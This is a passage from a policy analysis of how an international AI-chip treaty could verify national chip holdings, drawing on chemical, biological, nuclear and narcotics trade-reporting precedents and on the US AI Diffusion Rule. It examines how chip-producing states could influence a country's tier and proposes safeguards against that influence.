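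The table shows the results for four years of trade. The figures for 2015 come from the OPCW's report on its work in 2016, and those for 2019 from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). The last two rows come from the OPCW's annual reports (2024, 2025).

| Year of trade | Transfers above the declaration threshold | Transfers with a discrepancy | Share | States involved |
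|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 747 | 515 | 69% | 79 |
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2022 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, exporters' and importers' reports do not match in about seven in ten comparisons, although the convention has been in force since 1997 and most of its members have no apparent reason to misreport trade in chemicals such as triethanolamine. If reports under an AI treaty failed to match as often, a discrepancy would be almost no evidence that a state was hiding chips.

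The rate makes the reporting look somewhat worse than it is. The permitted difference is a fixed weight, so a 1 percent error is enough to cause a discrepancy in a trade of 10,000 tonnes. One transaction can also count as several discrepancies. In an example from the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022), an exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture and the importer declares its two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The totals match, but the OPCW's system records three discrepancies. The same could happen with AI chips if one customs office declared a server and the other declared the boards inside it.

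### Why the reports differ

Many discrepancies between exporters' and importers' reports have clerical causes. Companies report litres instead of kilograms, or the weight of a whole mixture instead of the listed chemical in it. Some countries use a comma as the decimal point, so "1,500 tonnes" can mean either fifteen hundred tonnes or one and a half. Year-end shipments and goods in free ports also cause discrepancies, as they do in general trade statistics.

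Other discrepancies arise when both governments follow their own rules. Some states require reports only from companies that trade more than a certain amount, so their totals leave out small traders even when those traders' combined trade is well above the threshold. In an example from the OPCW, one state therefore declares exports of 1.2 tonnes while its partner declares imports of 2.6 tonnes. An AI treaty that let each government exempt small importers would create the same problem.

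The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) reports that differences in national rules and data collection were the most common causes of discrepancies between exporters' and importers' reports for 2015. But this finding relies on the states' own explanations, and a government hiding imports could also blame a typing error.

Members had no common definition of "import" and "export" until 2008. Under the guidelines they adopted that year, the importer names the country that dispatched the goods, the exporter names the intended destination, and both ignore countries the goods only passed through. In the earlier example of servers sold from Taiwan through Singapore, Malaysia would report 600 servers from Singapore, which would match Singapore's own report. But the guidelines are voluntary, so one state can apply them while its trading partner does not.

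Members also tried common customs codes. Before 2017, seven listed chemicals, including the poison gas phosgene, fell under a single six-digit code. In January 2017, the World Customs Organization introduced more specific codes for the 33 most traded chemicals on the lists, which the OPCW hoped would help resolve discrepancies. But 70 percent of transfers had a discrepancy in 2023, compared with 69 percent in 2015. The codes may still have helped, since some countries were slow to adopt them and the rate might have risen without them. Even so, a common code for AI chips would probably not be enough to make exporters' and importers' reports agree.

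Reporting works much better for Schedule 1 chemicals. The sender and the receiver must both notify the OPCW before each transfer, then declare it again in their annual reports. In 2015, 2022 and 2023 combined, both sides reported 51 of 53 transfers. These transfers are few and usually tiny, and the published figures do not show whether the quantities agreed. Still, two governments can more easily agree on a particular shipment before it leaves than reconstruct a year's trade afterwards.

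### From a letter to an explanation

Each state's letter lists only that state's discrepancies, with a code that lets officials discuss a case by email without naming the chemical or the other country. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) suggests that officials check their declaration, look for patterns in earlier years, compare it with customs and licence records, and then ask the companies. If that fails, they should contact the other government. Some states' laws forbid officials to share companies' trade data, so they may only be able to give hints, such as the port of entry or an approximate date.

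A case can also close with part of the difference unexplained. In one of the OPCW's examples, an exporter declares 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and the importer declares 20. The exporter then finds that 20 tonnes of its shipments were a different chemical. This cuts the gap from 35 tonnes to 15, which is below the limit, so the OPCW no longer counts it as a discrepancy. If both states check their records and stand by their figures, they can report that they have not found a cause.

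Inspectors seldom trace chemical shipments. The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, when 5,072 facilities were open to inspection. Only ten of those inspections were at Schedule 3 sites. A company that trades chemicals but does not make or process them has no declared plant for inspectors to visit. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" almost anywhere in another member's territory, but none had done so by the end of 2024.

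Syria's case suggests that a government can delay for years even when the OPCW is sure something is wrong. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013 and amended that declaration 20 times over the next 11 years, with additions including a production plant, four research sites and six chemical warfare agents. The OPCW raised 26 issues and had resolved only seven by the end of 2024. One concerned traces of a warfare agent at a plant where Syria said it had never produced that agent. The evidence came from storage containers at the site rather than from trade reports. Consultations stopped for more than two years, mainly because Syria refused a visa to the OPCW team's lead technical expert, according to the OPCW.

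### Growth medium in Iraq

The best-known success of suppliers' records came in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and long-range missile programmes, and set up an inspection body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Iraq admitted only to some defensive biological research. Inspectors visited Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, in 1991 but did not establish what it was for. Iraq said the plant made animal feed.

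UNSCOM then looked at what Iraq had bought. Bacteria need a nutrient mixture called growth medium. Hospitals use small amounts of it to test patients for infections. UNSCOM used information from supplier countries and intelligence from some governments to establish that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals.

In April 1995, UNSCOM told the Security Council why it did not believe Iraq had imported 39 tonnes of growth medium for its hospitals. The hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them nearly two centuries, but the medium kept for only four or five years. Hospitals normally buy packages of up to a kilogram, whereas Iraq's supply came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Inspectors could account for only about 22 tonnes. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to regional hospitals, and that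 rioters had destroyed it there in 1991.

On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted producing anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin for use as weapons, but denied having filled any munitions with them. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling about 160 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and handed over a large collection of documents. It declared making about 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax.

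The purchase records therefore led to the first admission, but much of the rest came out only after a defection. The records were persuasive because the declared use was implausible by a factor of nearly 200. A state that declared 90,000 H100e but held 110,000 would show no such obvious discrepancy.

Inspectors later read too much into the same kind of gap. In January 2003, Hans Blix, the head of UNSCOM's successor, told the Security Council that Iraq's latest declaration omitted about 650 kilograms of growth medium it had earlier admitted importing, enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Blix did not claim that the anthrax existed, but the gap added to suspicions shortly before the American-led invasion. Investigators who searched Iraq afterwards found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining agent in 1991 and 1992. It had destroyed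 much of it in secret, without records that inspectors could verify.

Comparing purchases with holdings thus gave the right answer in 1995 and a misleading one in 2003. If owners scrap AI chips without witnesses, a treaty body could likewise be unable to establish what happened to them.

### Nuclear exports

Inspectors also uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme after the war, which led the IAEA's members to agree on a model Additional Protocol in 1997. More than 140 states now have an Additional Protocol in force, which gives the IAEA information about equipment as well as nuclear material.

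For each export of listed equipment, such as centrifuge parts, the exporting state reports to the IAEA what it sent, how much, when, and where the buyer intends to use it. These reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Importing states do not routinely report these exports, but the IAEA can ask an importer to confirm the exporter's report within 60 days. The IAEA may also ask to visit the location the importer names, usually with 24 hours' notice. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way.

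Under this arrangement, importers avoid much of the paperwork that produces the OPCW's mismatches, but the IAEA has fewer chances to notice an export that the exporter doesn't report. If a chip exporter and a hidden buyer worked together to conceal a sale, verifiers who asked the importer only about reported sales would never ask about that one.

The protocol's list covers equipment designed specifically for nuclear use, but a secret programme can also buy general-purpose pumps, valves and machine tools. After investigators exposed the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, the IAEA set up a unit in 2004 to study nuclear trade. Its analysts use customs statistics and other open sources, and ask governments to encourage companies to report suspicious enquiries voluntarily. Enquiries that companies turn down never appear in trade statistics, but they can reveal what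 a buyer was trying to build. Chip sellers could report refused orders in the same way.

Iran's case shows how a supplier's confirmation can expose an unreported import. In 2003, after China had confirmed to the IAEA that it made the sale, Iran acknowledged importing 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991. Its safeguards agreement had required it to report the import, but it had not done so. The shipment included 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Inspectors found that about 1.9 kilograms of the gas were missing. Iran blamed leaking valves, but admitted later that year that it had used some of the gas to test centrifuges.

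The missing gas was only 0.2 percent of the hexafluoride. Inspectors could take such a small amount seriously because they were able to examine the containers and compare Iran's explanation with evidence from other sites. A count of chips based on trade statistics would never be accurate enough to show a discrepancy of two chips in a thousand.

### Permits for medicines

International drug control relies less on finding mismatches afterwards and more on preventing them. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, a shipment of morphine, for example, requires permission from both governments:

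1. The importing government issues a certificate for a stated quantity.
2. The exporting government checks the certificate and issues an export authorisation, a copy of which travels with the goods.
3. After delivery, the importing government returns the authorisation with a note of how much arrived.

Both governments also send statistics to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent expert body under the treaty. Each country gives the INCB an annual estimate of its medical and scientific needs. If exports of a drug to a country exceed its estimate, the INCB can notify the treaty's members, who must then stop authorising further exports of that drug to the country for the rest of the year, with some exceptions. The INCB can ask governments to explain differences in their figures, but its staff may not inspect a warehouse without the host government's consent.

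The evidence on how well this works consists mostly of detected diversions, not a yearly mismatch rate like the OPCW's. The INCB has reported for years that narcotic drugs are rarely diverted from lawful international trade. Experience with psychotropic drugs, which are covered by a separate 1971 convention, gives some idea of why. Traffickers once diverted tonnes of stimulants and sedatives such as methaqualone from lawful trade, often with forged import papers. In 1981, governments began voluntarily giving the INCB estimates of their needs for the more tightly controlled psychotropic drugs, so that exporters could recognise implausible orders. The INCB has reported hardly any diversions of these drugs from international trade since 1990.

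The estimates do not account for all of the improvement, because many countries also banned methaqualone or stopped making it. But they let an exporting government question an order before it ships, when refusing it can still prevent diversion. A chip treaty could require an importing state to confirm each large order to the treaty body before the seller ships it. A state that wanted to hide chips would then have to refuse them or arrange for another state to accept them.

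### What the four systems had in common

The four systems combined shared codes, reporting duties, the right to ask questions and physical access in different ways.

| System | Shared product code | Duties on both sides | Body that can ask questions | Access to the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, Schedules 2 and 3 | For the most traded chemicals | Annual totals from both | OPCW | Routine visits to declared plants; challenge inspections never used |
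| Iraq | None needed for the medium | Iraq declared; suppliers answered requests | UNSCOM | Very broad, by order of the Security Council |
| Nuclear equipment | Agreed list, but few exact customs codes | Exporter reports; importer confirms on request | IAEA | Yes, with limits |
| Narcotic drugs | Agreed list of substances | Permits and statistics from both | INCB | Only with consent |

In the chemical trade, both sides report using shared codes and the OPCW asks about discrepancies, yet most of the reports still don't match. UNSCOM's inspectors got an admission from Iraq without shared codes or routine reports from suppliers. However, UNSCOM could concentrate on one country under heavy sanctions, while the OPCW handles hundreds of discrepancies a year among members that are mostly cooperating. A treaty body that wanted to question a powerful state could expect conditions closer to the OPCW's.

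Physical access mattered most when inspectors already had a specific question. They had been to Al Hakam four years before Iraq's admission, but did not yet know how much growth medium Iraq had imported. Once trade records showed the amount, they could ask Iraq about it and use their access to sites to check the answer.

### Where AI chips differ

Several of the OPCW's problems would be much smaller for chips. Eighty states have declared a total of 5,502 chemical facilities under the convention, whereas perhaps a dozen companies could account for most new AI chips. Chips are counted rather than measured in litres, and they cannot be diluted. A customs officer cannot tell one tonne of triethanolamine from another, but the exporter and importer of a server could both report its serial number. The treaty body could then match a December export with a January import automatically, and would know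 which servers to ask about when the reports disagreed.

Chips also still exist after delivery, so a state that says it still has 1,000 servers can show them to inspectors. Factories turn chemicals into other products and bacteria consume growth medium, so inspectors may have only the owner's account of what happened to those materials.

Speed is a greater difficulty. The chemicals that got their own customs codes in 2017 had been on the convention's lists for 20 years, while Nvidia brings out new chips almost every year. This is another reason to define chip codes by performance, not by product name. Investigations may also be too slow. Iraq admitted its purchases seven years after making them, and Iran acknowledged its import after 12. After that long, most AI chips would be near the end of their useful lives, and the state would already have used them.

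Resale would leave another gap in the records. A factory that buys a Schedule 3 chemical normally uses it up, but a company can run a server for two years and then sell it. Import and export reports would record that sale only if the server crossed a border. A permit system like the one for narcotics would record lawful resales abroad, but a treaty that attributed chips to their owners would also need reports of sales within a country.

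These systems do not have to account for remote use. The OPCW's guidelines treat an import or export as a physical movement of a chemical, and a factory cannot use phosphorus trichloride that is stored in another country. Chips can be used from abroad, so even perfectly matched reports of chip shipments would leave out the computing power that customers rent from other countries.

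## The influence of chip-producing states over a country's tier

Most of the outside evidence about AI chips would come from a few governments and the companies under their jurisdiction. These governments would also be parties to the treaty, with their own chips to declare and with allies and rivals among the countries being examined. They could influence another country's tier even if every record they supplied was genuine.

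### From holding records to shaping the result

The simplest way for a chip-producing state to influence a country's tier is to withhold a record. Suppose a country holds 110,000 H100e and declares 90,000, and a chip-producing ally's export licence files are the only outside evidence of the other 20,000. If the ally withholds those files, the country stays in the lower tier.

An exporter could also release its records selectively. In the earlier example, one unrecorded re-export raised the estimated chance that a state belonged in the top tier from 7 percent to 65 percent. An exporter could produce the higher figure by handing over the import records and withholding the re-export record.

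When a state hands over its evidence also matters. In December 2002, the US government accused Iraq of seeking uranium from Niger. The IAEA asked for the evidence but did not receive the documents until February 2003. It compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and found that they were forgeries. It reported this on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq.

Whoever chooses the unit can also change a state's tier. Conversions in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, imply that Nvidia's GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, or 3.8 times that of an H100. That rating reflects its speed on 4-bit numbers. On 16-bit numbers it is roughly as fast as a B200, which counts as 2.27 H100e. A state with 30,000 GB300s would hold 114,000 H100e by the 4-bit measure and about 68,000 by the 16-bit measure. If the top tier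 began at 100,000 H100e, the state would be in it only by the 4-bit measure.

Governments can also put pressure on companies. In April 2025, a letter from the US government was enough to stop Nvidia's sales of the H20 to China. Later that year, the Dutch government took temporary control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of ordinary chips based in the Netherlands, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant. A government with that much power over a company could probably influence which records the company gives inspectors.

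An exporter can keep a state below a threshold by refusing to sell it chips. The state would avoid the duties of the higher tier, but it would also go without any governing-body seat or quota that the treaty reserved for large holders. If the treaty counted chips by territory, the exporter could also push a state over a threshold. A host country with 90,000 H100e would enter the top tier if the exporter let one of the exporter's own companies build a data centre there with another 20,000.

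### Six different positions

The six main chip-producing economies hold different parts of the evidence.

| Government | Important companies | What their records could show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Chip sales by model, and licensed exports | Later owners, and unlicensed resales abroad |
| Taiwan | TSMC, Foxconn | Processors made and servers shipped | Final users |
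| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | High-bandwidth memory delivered | Where the finished chips went |
| Netherlands | ASML | Lithography machines in each factory | Number and type of chips made |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Advantest | Production and testing equipment in each factory | Number and type of chips made |
| China | Huawei, SMIC | Chips made in China | Outsiders hold no copy |

The United States has by far the most influence over an importing country's tier. It has the licence files and the largest chip designers, and its rules apply to many chips that never enter its territory. Taiwan's records are at least as good for counting production, but its diplomatic position is weak because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which the IAEA inspects Taiwanese facilities through an agreement with Taiwan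 and the United States. That would bring Taiwan's records into the treaty, but the United States would be a party to the agreement that did so.

Taiwan has also used chips as leverage. In September 2025, it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa during a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended them within days.

South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan have less influence over a particular importer's tier, because their main companies usually do not know where the finished chips go. They have more influence over chip producers, because their records could set an upper limit on estimates of another country's output and they could cut off a factory's supplies. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean chip and display makers needed. Japan said it did so because South Korea's export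 controls were weak, while South Korea called it retaliation.

China both imports and produces chips. Its declarations can be checked against American and Taiwanese records of the chips it imports, but only China has full records of the chips it makes. It could refuse to share those records, or use them to protect a country that had bought from Huawei.

### The US AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three tiers with different access to advanced AI chips.

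| Class | Examples | Treatment of chip purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 18 partners | Germany, Japan, Taiwan, United Kingdom | Generally no licence for companies based there, if they certified compliance |
| Most other countries | India, Malaysia, Poland, Switzerland | Licences up to a national cap of 790 million TPP until the end of 2027 |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Iran, Russia | Presumption of refusal |

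The cap equals about 50,000 H100s. The US government could double it for a country that promised to protect the chips.

Unlike the treaty tiers discussed so far, which depend on how much computing power a country holds, the Diffusion Rule's classes depended on how far the US government trusted each country. To qualify as a partner, a country had to have measures against diversion and an environment in which companies would use AI to further the security interests it shared with the United States. American officials judged whether it met both conditions. Ten of the European Union's 27 members qualified.

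One stated reason for the rule's worldwide licence requirement was to give the US government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* included a public dashboard for comparing the computing power licensed to each country with that country's cap.

That figure could have been far below a country's real stock. It left out purchases of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, and chips for data-centre operators that the US government had approved separately. Suppose a country received 50,000 H100s under ordinary licences, ten small buyers bought 1,700 each, and an approved American operator installed 200,000. The dashboard would have shown 50,000 H100s when the country had 267,000.

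Countries in the middle tier objected to the caps and to their ranking. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent their exclusion from the top tier, given their support for US security policy. It judged that Malaysia would lose the most. Malaysia's data-centre capacity was about 100 megawatts in 2023, and analysts projected that it would reach 3,500 megawatts by 2027. The American company Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there, but the rule barred approved operators from placing more than 7 percent of their computing power in any one middle-tier country.

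CSIS also pointed out that the cap would allow fewer chips as they became faster, from 50,000 H100s to about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s. The permitted computing power would stay the same but shrink relative to what leading developers were using. The Bureau of Industry and Security meant to keep other countries behind. It set the separate limits for approved national operators about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

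The damage was likely to be uneven. More than three-quarters of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the 18 partner countries, and CSIS said some buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia would find chips easier to get. But CSIS also warned that middle-tier countries might jointly develop alternatives to American technology.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it had told enforcement staff not to apply it and promised a replacement. The administration said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The announcement did not repeal the rule, and Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the head of the Government Accountability Office to determine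 the announcement's legal status.

The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster points out that the US government kept one important part, which applies its controls worldwide to AI chips made abroad with American technology.

A Thai buyer was therefore due to come under a national cap in May 2025, was spared it two days beforehand, and has needed a licence since November 2026. These changes followed American policy, not a count of Thailand's chips. If a treaty let an exporting state classify other countries, a country could change tier in the same way after an election in that state.

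### Favouring buyers with American headquarters

The November 2026 rule exempts American-owned companies from licensing, so a Thai company and an American-owned company seeking the same chips for neighbouring sites in Bangkok face different procedures.

An industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects the exemption to help Amazon, Microsoft and Google, while Thai operators face delays and higher costs. The source works in the affected industry and made this forecast on the day the rule took effect. There is also a security argument for the exemption, since US authorities can more easily investigate and punish American companies.

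The exemption could still affect Thailand's tier. If American companies bought most of the new chips, a treaty that counted chips by territory would assign them to Thailand, while one that counted by ownership would assign them to the United States. The US government would therefore have an interest in the counting rule as well as in the sales.

The licensing office also has commercial aims. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, and the United States is committed to promoting its technology abroad. A country that lost a tier dispute could reasonably ask for someone else to check the office's shipment data, although these aims do not make the data false.

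Distrust has already affected the chip trade. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that H20 chips could reveal their location or be turned off remotely, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Nvidia denied that the chips contained a back door. CSIS warns that buyers who see American chips as a means of control may turn to suppliers they consider more neutral. If buyers switched, American records would cover a smaller share of the world's chips.

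### Importers are easier to check than producers

If a country imports all its AI chips, other countries will have some record of them. A country that produces chips can install some that never cross a border, and a close ally of the United States may be able to import them without a licence. These gaps in the records matter most for countries with a medium amount of computing power, close to a tier threshold.

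Suppose two countries each hold 110,000 H100e and declare 90,000. The first is an importer whose purchases all need American licences, so inspectors might estimate its stock with a standard error of 5,000. The second makes some chips and buys the rest without licences, so the error might be 15,000. If inspectors accepted a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in both cases, they would have a 99 percent chance of detecting the first country's false declaration and a 38 percent chance of detecting the second's.

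Producers could reply that they would have to declare their chips and admit inspectors too. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a good precedent for such access. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to monitor the exits of each other's former missile plants for 13 years. Inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and X-ray some of them. AI chips are much easier to hide in a truck, so inspectors would also need the factory's production and test logs.

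Equal duties would still not make the checks equally strong, because inspectors would have less outside information about undeclared chips in producer countries.

Taiwanese and South Korean production records would help inspectors estimate the American stock. Inspectors could also subtract the rest of the world's chips from total production. If the world had 25 million H100e, with a standard error of 1 million, and other countries held 8 million, with a standard error of 500,000, the American stock would be 17 million, with a standard error of about 1.1 million. That estimate is precise enough to place the United States in the top tier, but inspectors could miss a quota breach of several hundred thousand H100e.

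The subtraction does not work for China, because the production total would leave out Chinese-made chips unless China supplied the figures. Companies in other countries may also hide Chinese-made chips. In May 2025, the US government warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could break American export controls and lead to penalties including imprisonment (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). A company that already had these chips would have a reason not to report them to its own government. A treaty could reduce this problem by forbidding members to use declarations in export-control cases.

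Producers might also control the inspections. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's stronger rule, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and the accused state has no vote. Nobody has yet tested that rule against any country.

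### Evidence from intelligence agencies

Where trade records are incomplete, inspectors may depend on intelligence from governments. The IAEA has no spies or spy satellites, and Scher and colleagues say that information from member states helped its investigations of Iran and North Korea.

The IAEA also had its own evidence in North Korea. Its analysis of nuclear samples in 1992 suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite images then showed two undisclosed sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. The IAEA demanded access in February 1993. North Korea refused, and the following month it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

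The Iranian case was harder to judge because much of the evidence consisted of documents. From 2005, the United States and other governments gave the IAEA material describing work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called it a forgery. In 2008, the IAEA reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. Iran therefore had to answer accusations without seeing all the evidence, and the IAEA could not share the documents without losing the trust of the governments that supplied them.

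By 2011 the IAEA had information from more than ten member states and considered it credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that, until the end of 2003, Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive. Iran continued to deny this. The intelligence was probably right about the main point, but the dispute lasted ten years, longer than the useful life of many AI chips.

Evidence about chips should often be easier to share. An invoice with a serial number reveals less about a government's sources than an intercepted message does, and inspectors can ask to see the chip. But the United States and China would have a large advantage in intelligence, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would increase it. The draft would require the treaty's technical body to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered, but would not require them to share all their own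 intelligence in return.

### Chips as a reward for joining

Scher and colleagues see control over chip supply as a way to make a treaty work. Their draft would presume approval for chip sales to members and refusal for sales to non-members, which would give countries a reason to join, accept monitoring and report honestly.

The strongest case for letting chip-producing states keep some influence is that a treaty without their cooperation would have poor records and little to offer members. Their control of supply can also encourage compliance between inspections, because a country that expects to need new chips every few years risks more by lying.

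But the reward only works if countries can rely on it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises cooperation on civilian nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. Supporters argued that the exception brought more Indian facilities under inspection, while critics said it gave India this cooperation without requiring it to give up its weapons. Chip exporters could make similar exceptions for important allies.

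Under the draft, the technical body would approve chip sales, but either Council member could veto its decisions. This would stop the United States from changing the rules alone, as it did with the Diffusion Rule. It would not help a country that both governments wanted to exclude, or one caught in a dispute between them.

### Safeguards on the use of records

A treaty could limit producers' influence with the safeguards below. None is in force for AI chips, but most have at least a partial precedent.

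| Safeguard | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties on all producers | Montreal Protocol reports of production, imports and exports | Depends on the producer's own figures |
| Second independent source before a tier changes | North Korea in 1992–93, in practice rather than by rule | Misses more false declarations |
| Disclosure and a right of reply | Clarification procedure of the Chemical Weapons Convention | Governments may refuse to share secrets |
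| Review by a neutral body | UN Ombudsperson for a terrorism sanctions list | Needs access to the evidence |
| Cryptographic commitment | Website certificates | Does not reveal omitted records |

Reporting duties should cover chip production, domestic sales and exports, including chips that companies make for their own use. The Montreal Protocol also offers a model for the unit of measurement. Its annex lists a weight for each chemical, which no exporter can change alone. An AI treaty could list a weight for each chip model in the same way and set a deadline for rating new ones.

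A second source protects an accused country only if its errors are independent of the first's. An American licence and a Taiwanese export permit may both repeat what the seller wrote. A physical count or the cloud provider's records would be a better second source. In the earlier example of 100 states, a single test caught about three of the five that were hiding chips and wrongly flagged about five honest ones. If inspectors required two independent tests of that quality to agree, they would wrongly flag an honest state about once every four years, but would catch fewer than two of the five. They could still use a single positive result to justify further questions or a visit.

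A country also needs to see the evidence to correct it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member must answer another member's request for clarification within ten days. Scher and colleagues propose five days, with an acknowledgement within 36 hours. That may be enough time to confirm one large data centre, but probably not to trace thousands of chips through several dealers. A treaty could give countries longer to dispute a tier and let inspectors visit in the meantime.

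If a government will not show its evidence to the accused, a neutral reviewer could examine it. In 2008, the European Union's highest court ruled against sanctions on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN terrorism list, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The UN Security Council created an Ombudsperson the following year to review such cases. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone from the list has taken effect unless every member of the sanctions committee opposes it or one member refers the matter to the Security Council. Governments can still withhold secret information from the Ombudsperson. A chip treaty could bar any tier change that relied on evidence the reviewer had not seen.

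Cryptographic commitments, which Cankaya proposes for TSMC's chip list, would make it harder to alter records during a dispute. Exporters could commit to their shipment and re-export lists every quarter, before anyone calculated a country's stock. The treaty body would still need the lists and a deadline for handing them over, because a commitment does not force an exporter to disclose them.

None of these measures would stop a producer from refusing to sell chips. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group notify one another when they refuse certain exports, partly so that the buyer cannot go to another supplier. A chip treaty could similarly require exporters to report refusals, and their reasons, to the treaty body. Other members could then at least see whether most refusals affected countries just below a threshold.
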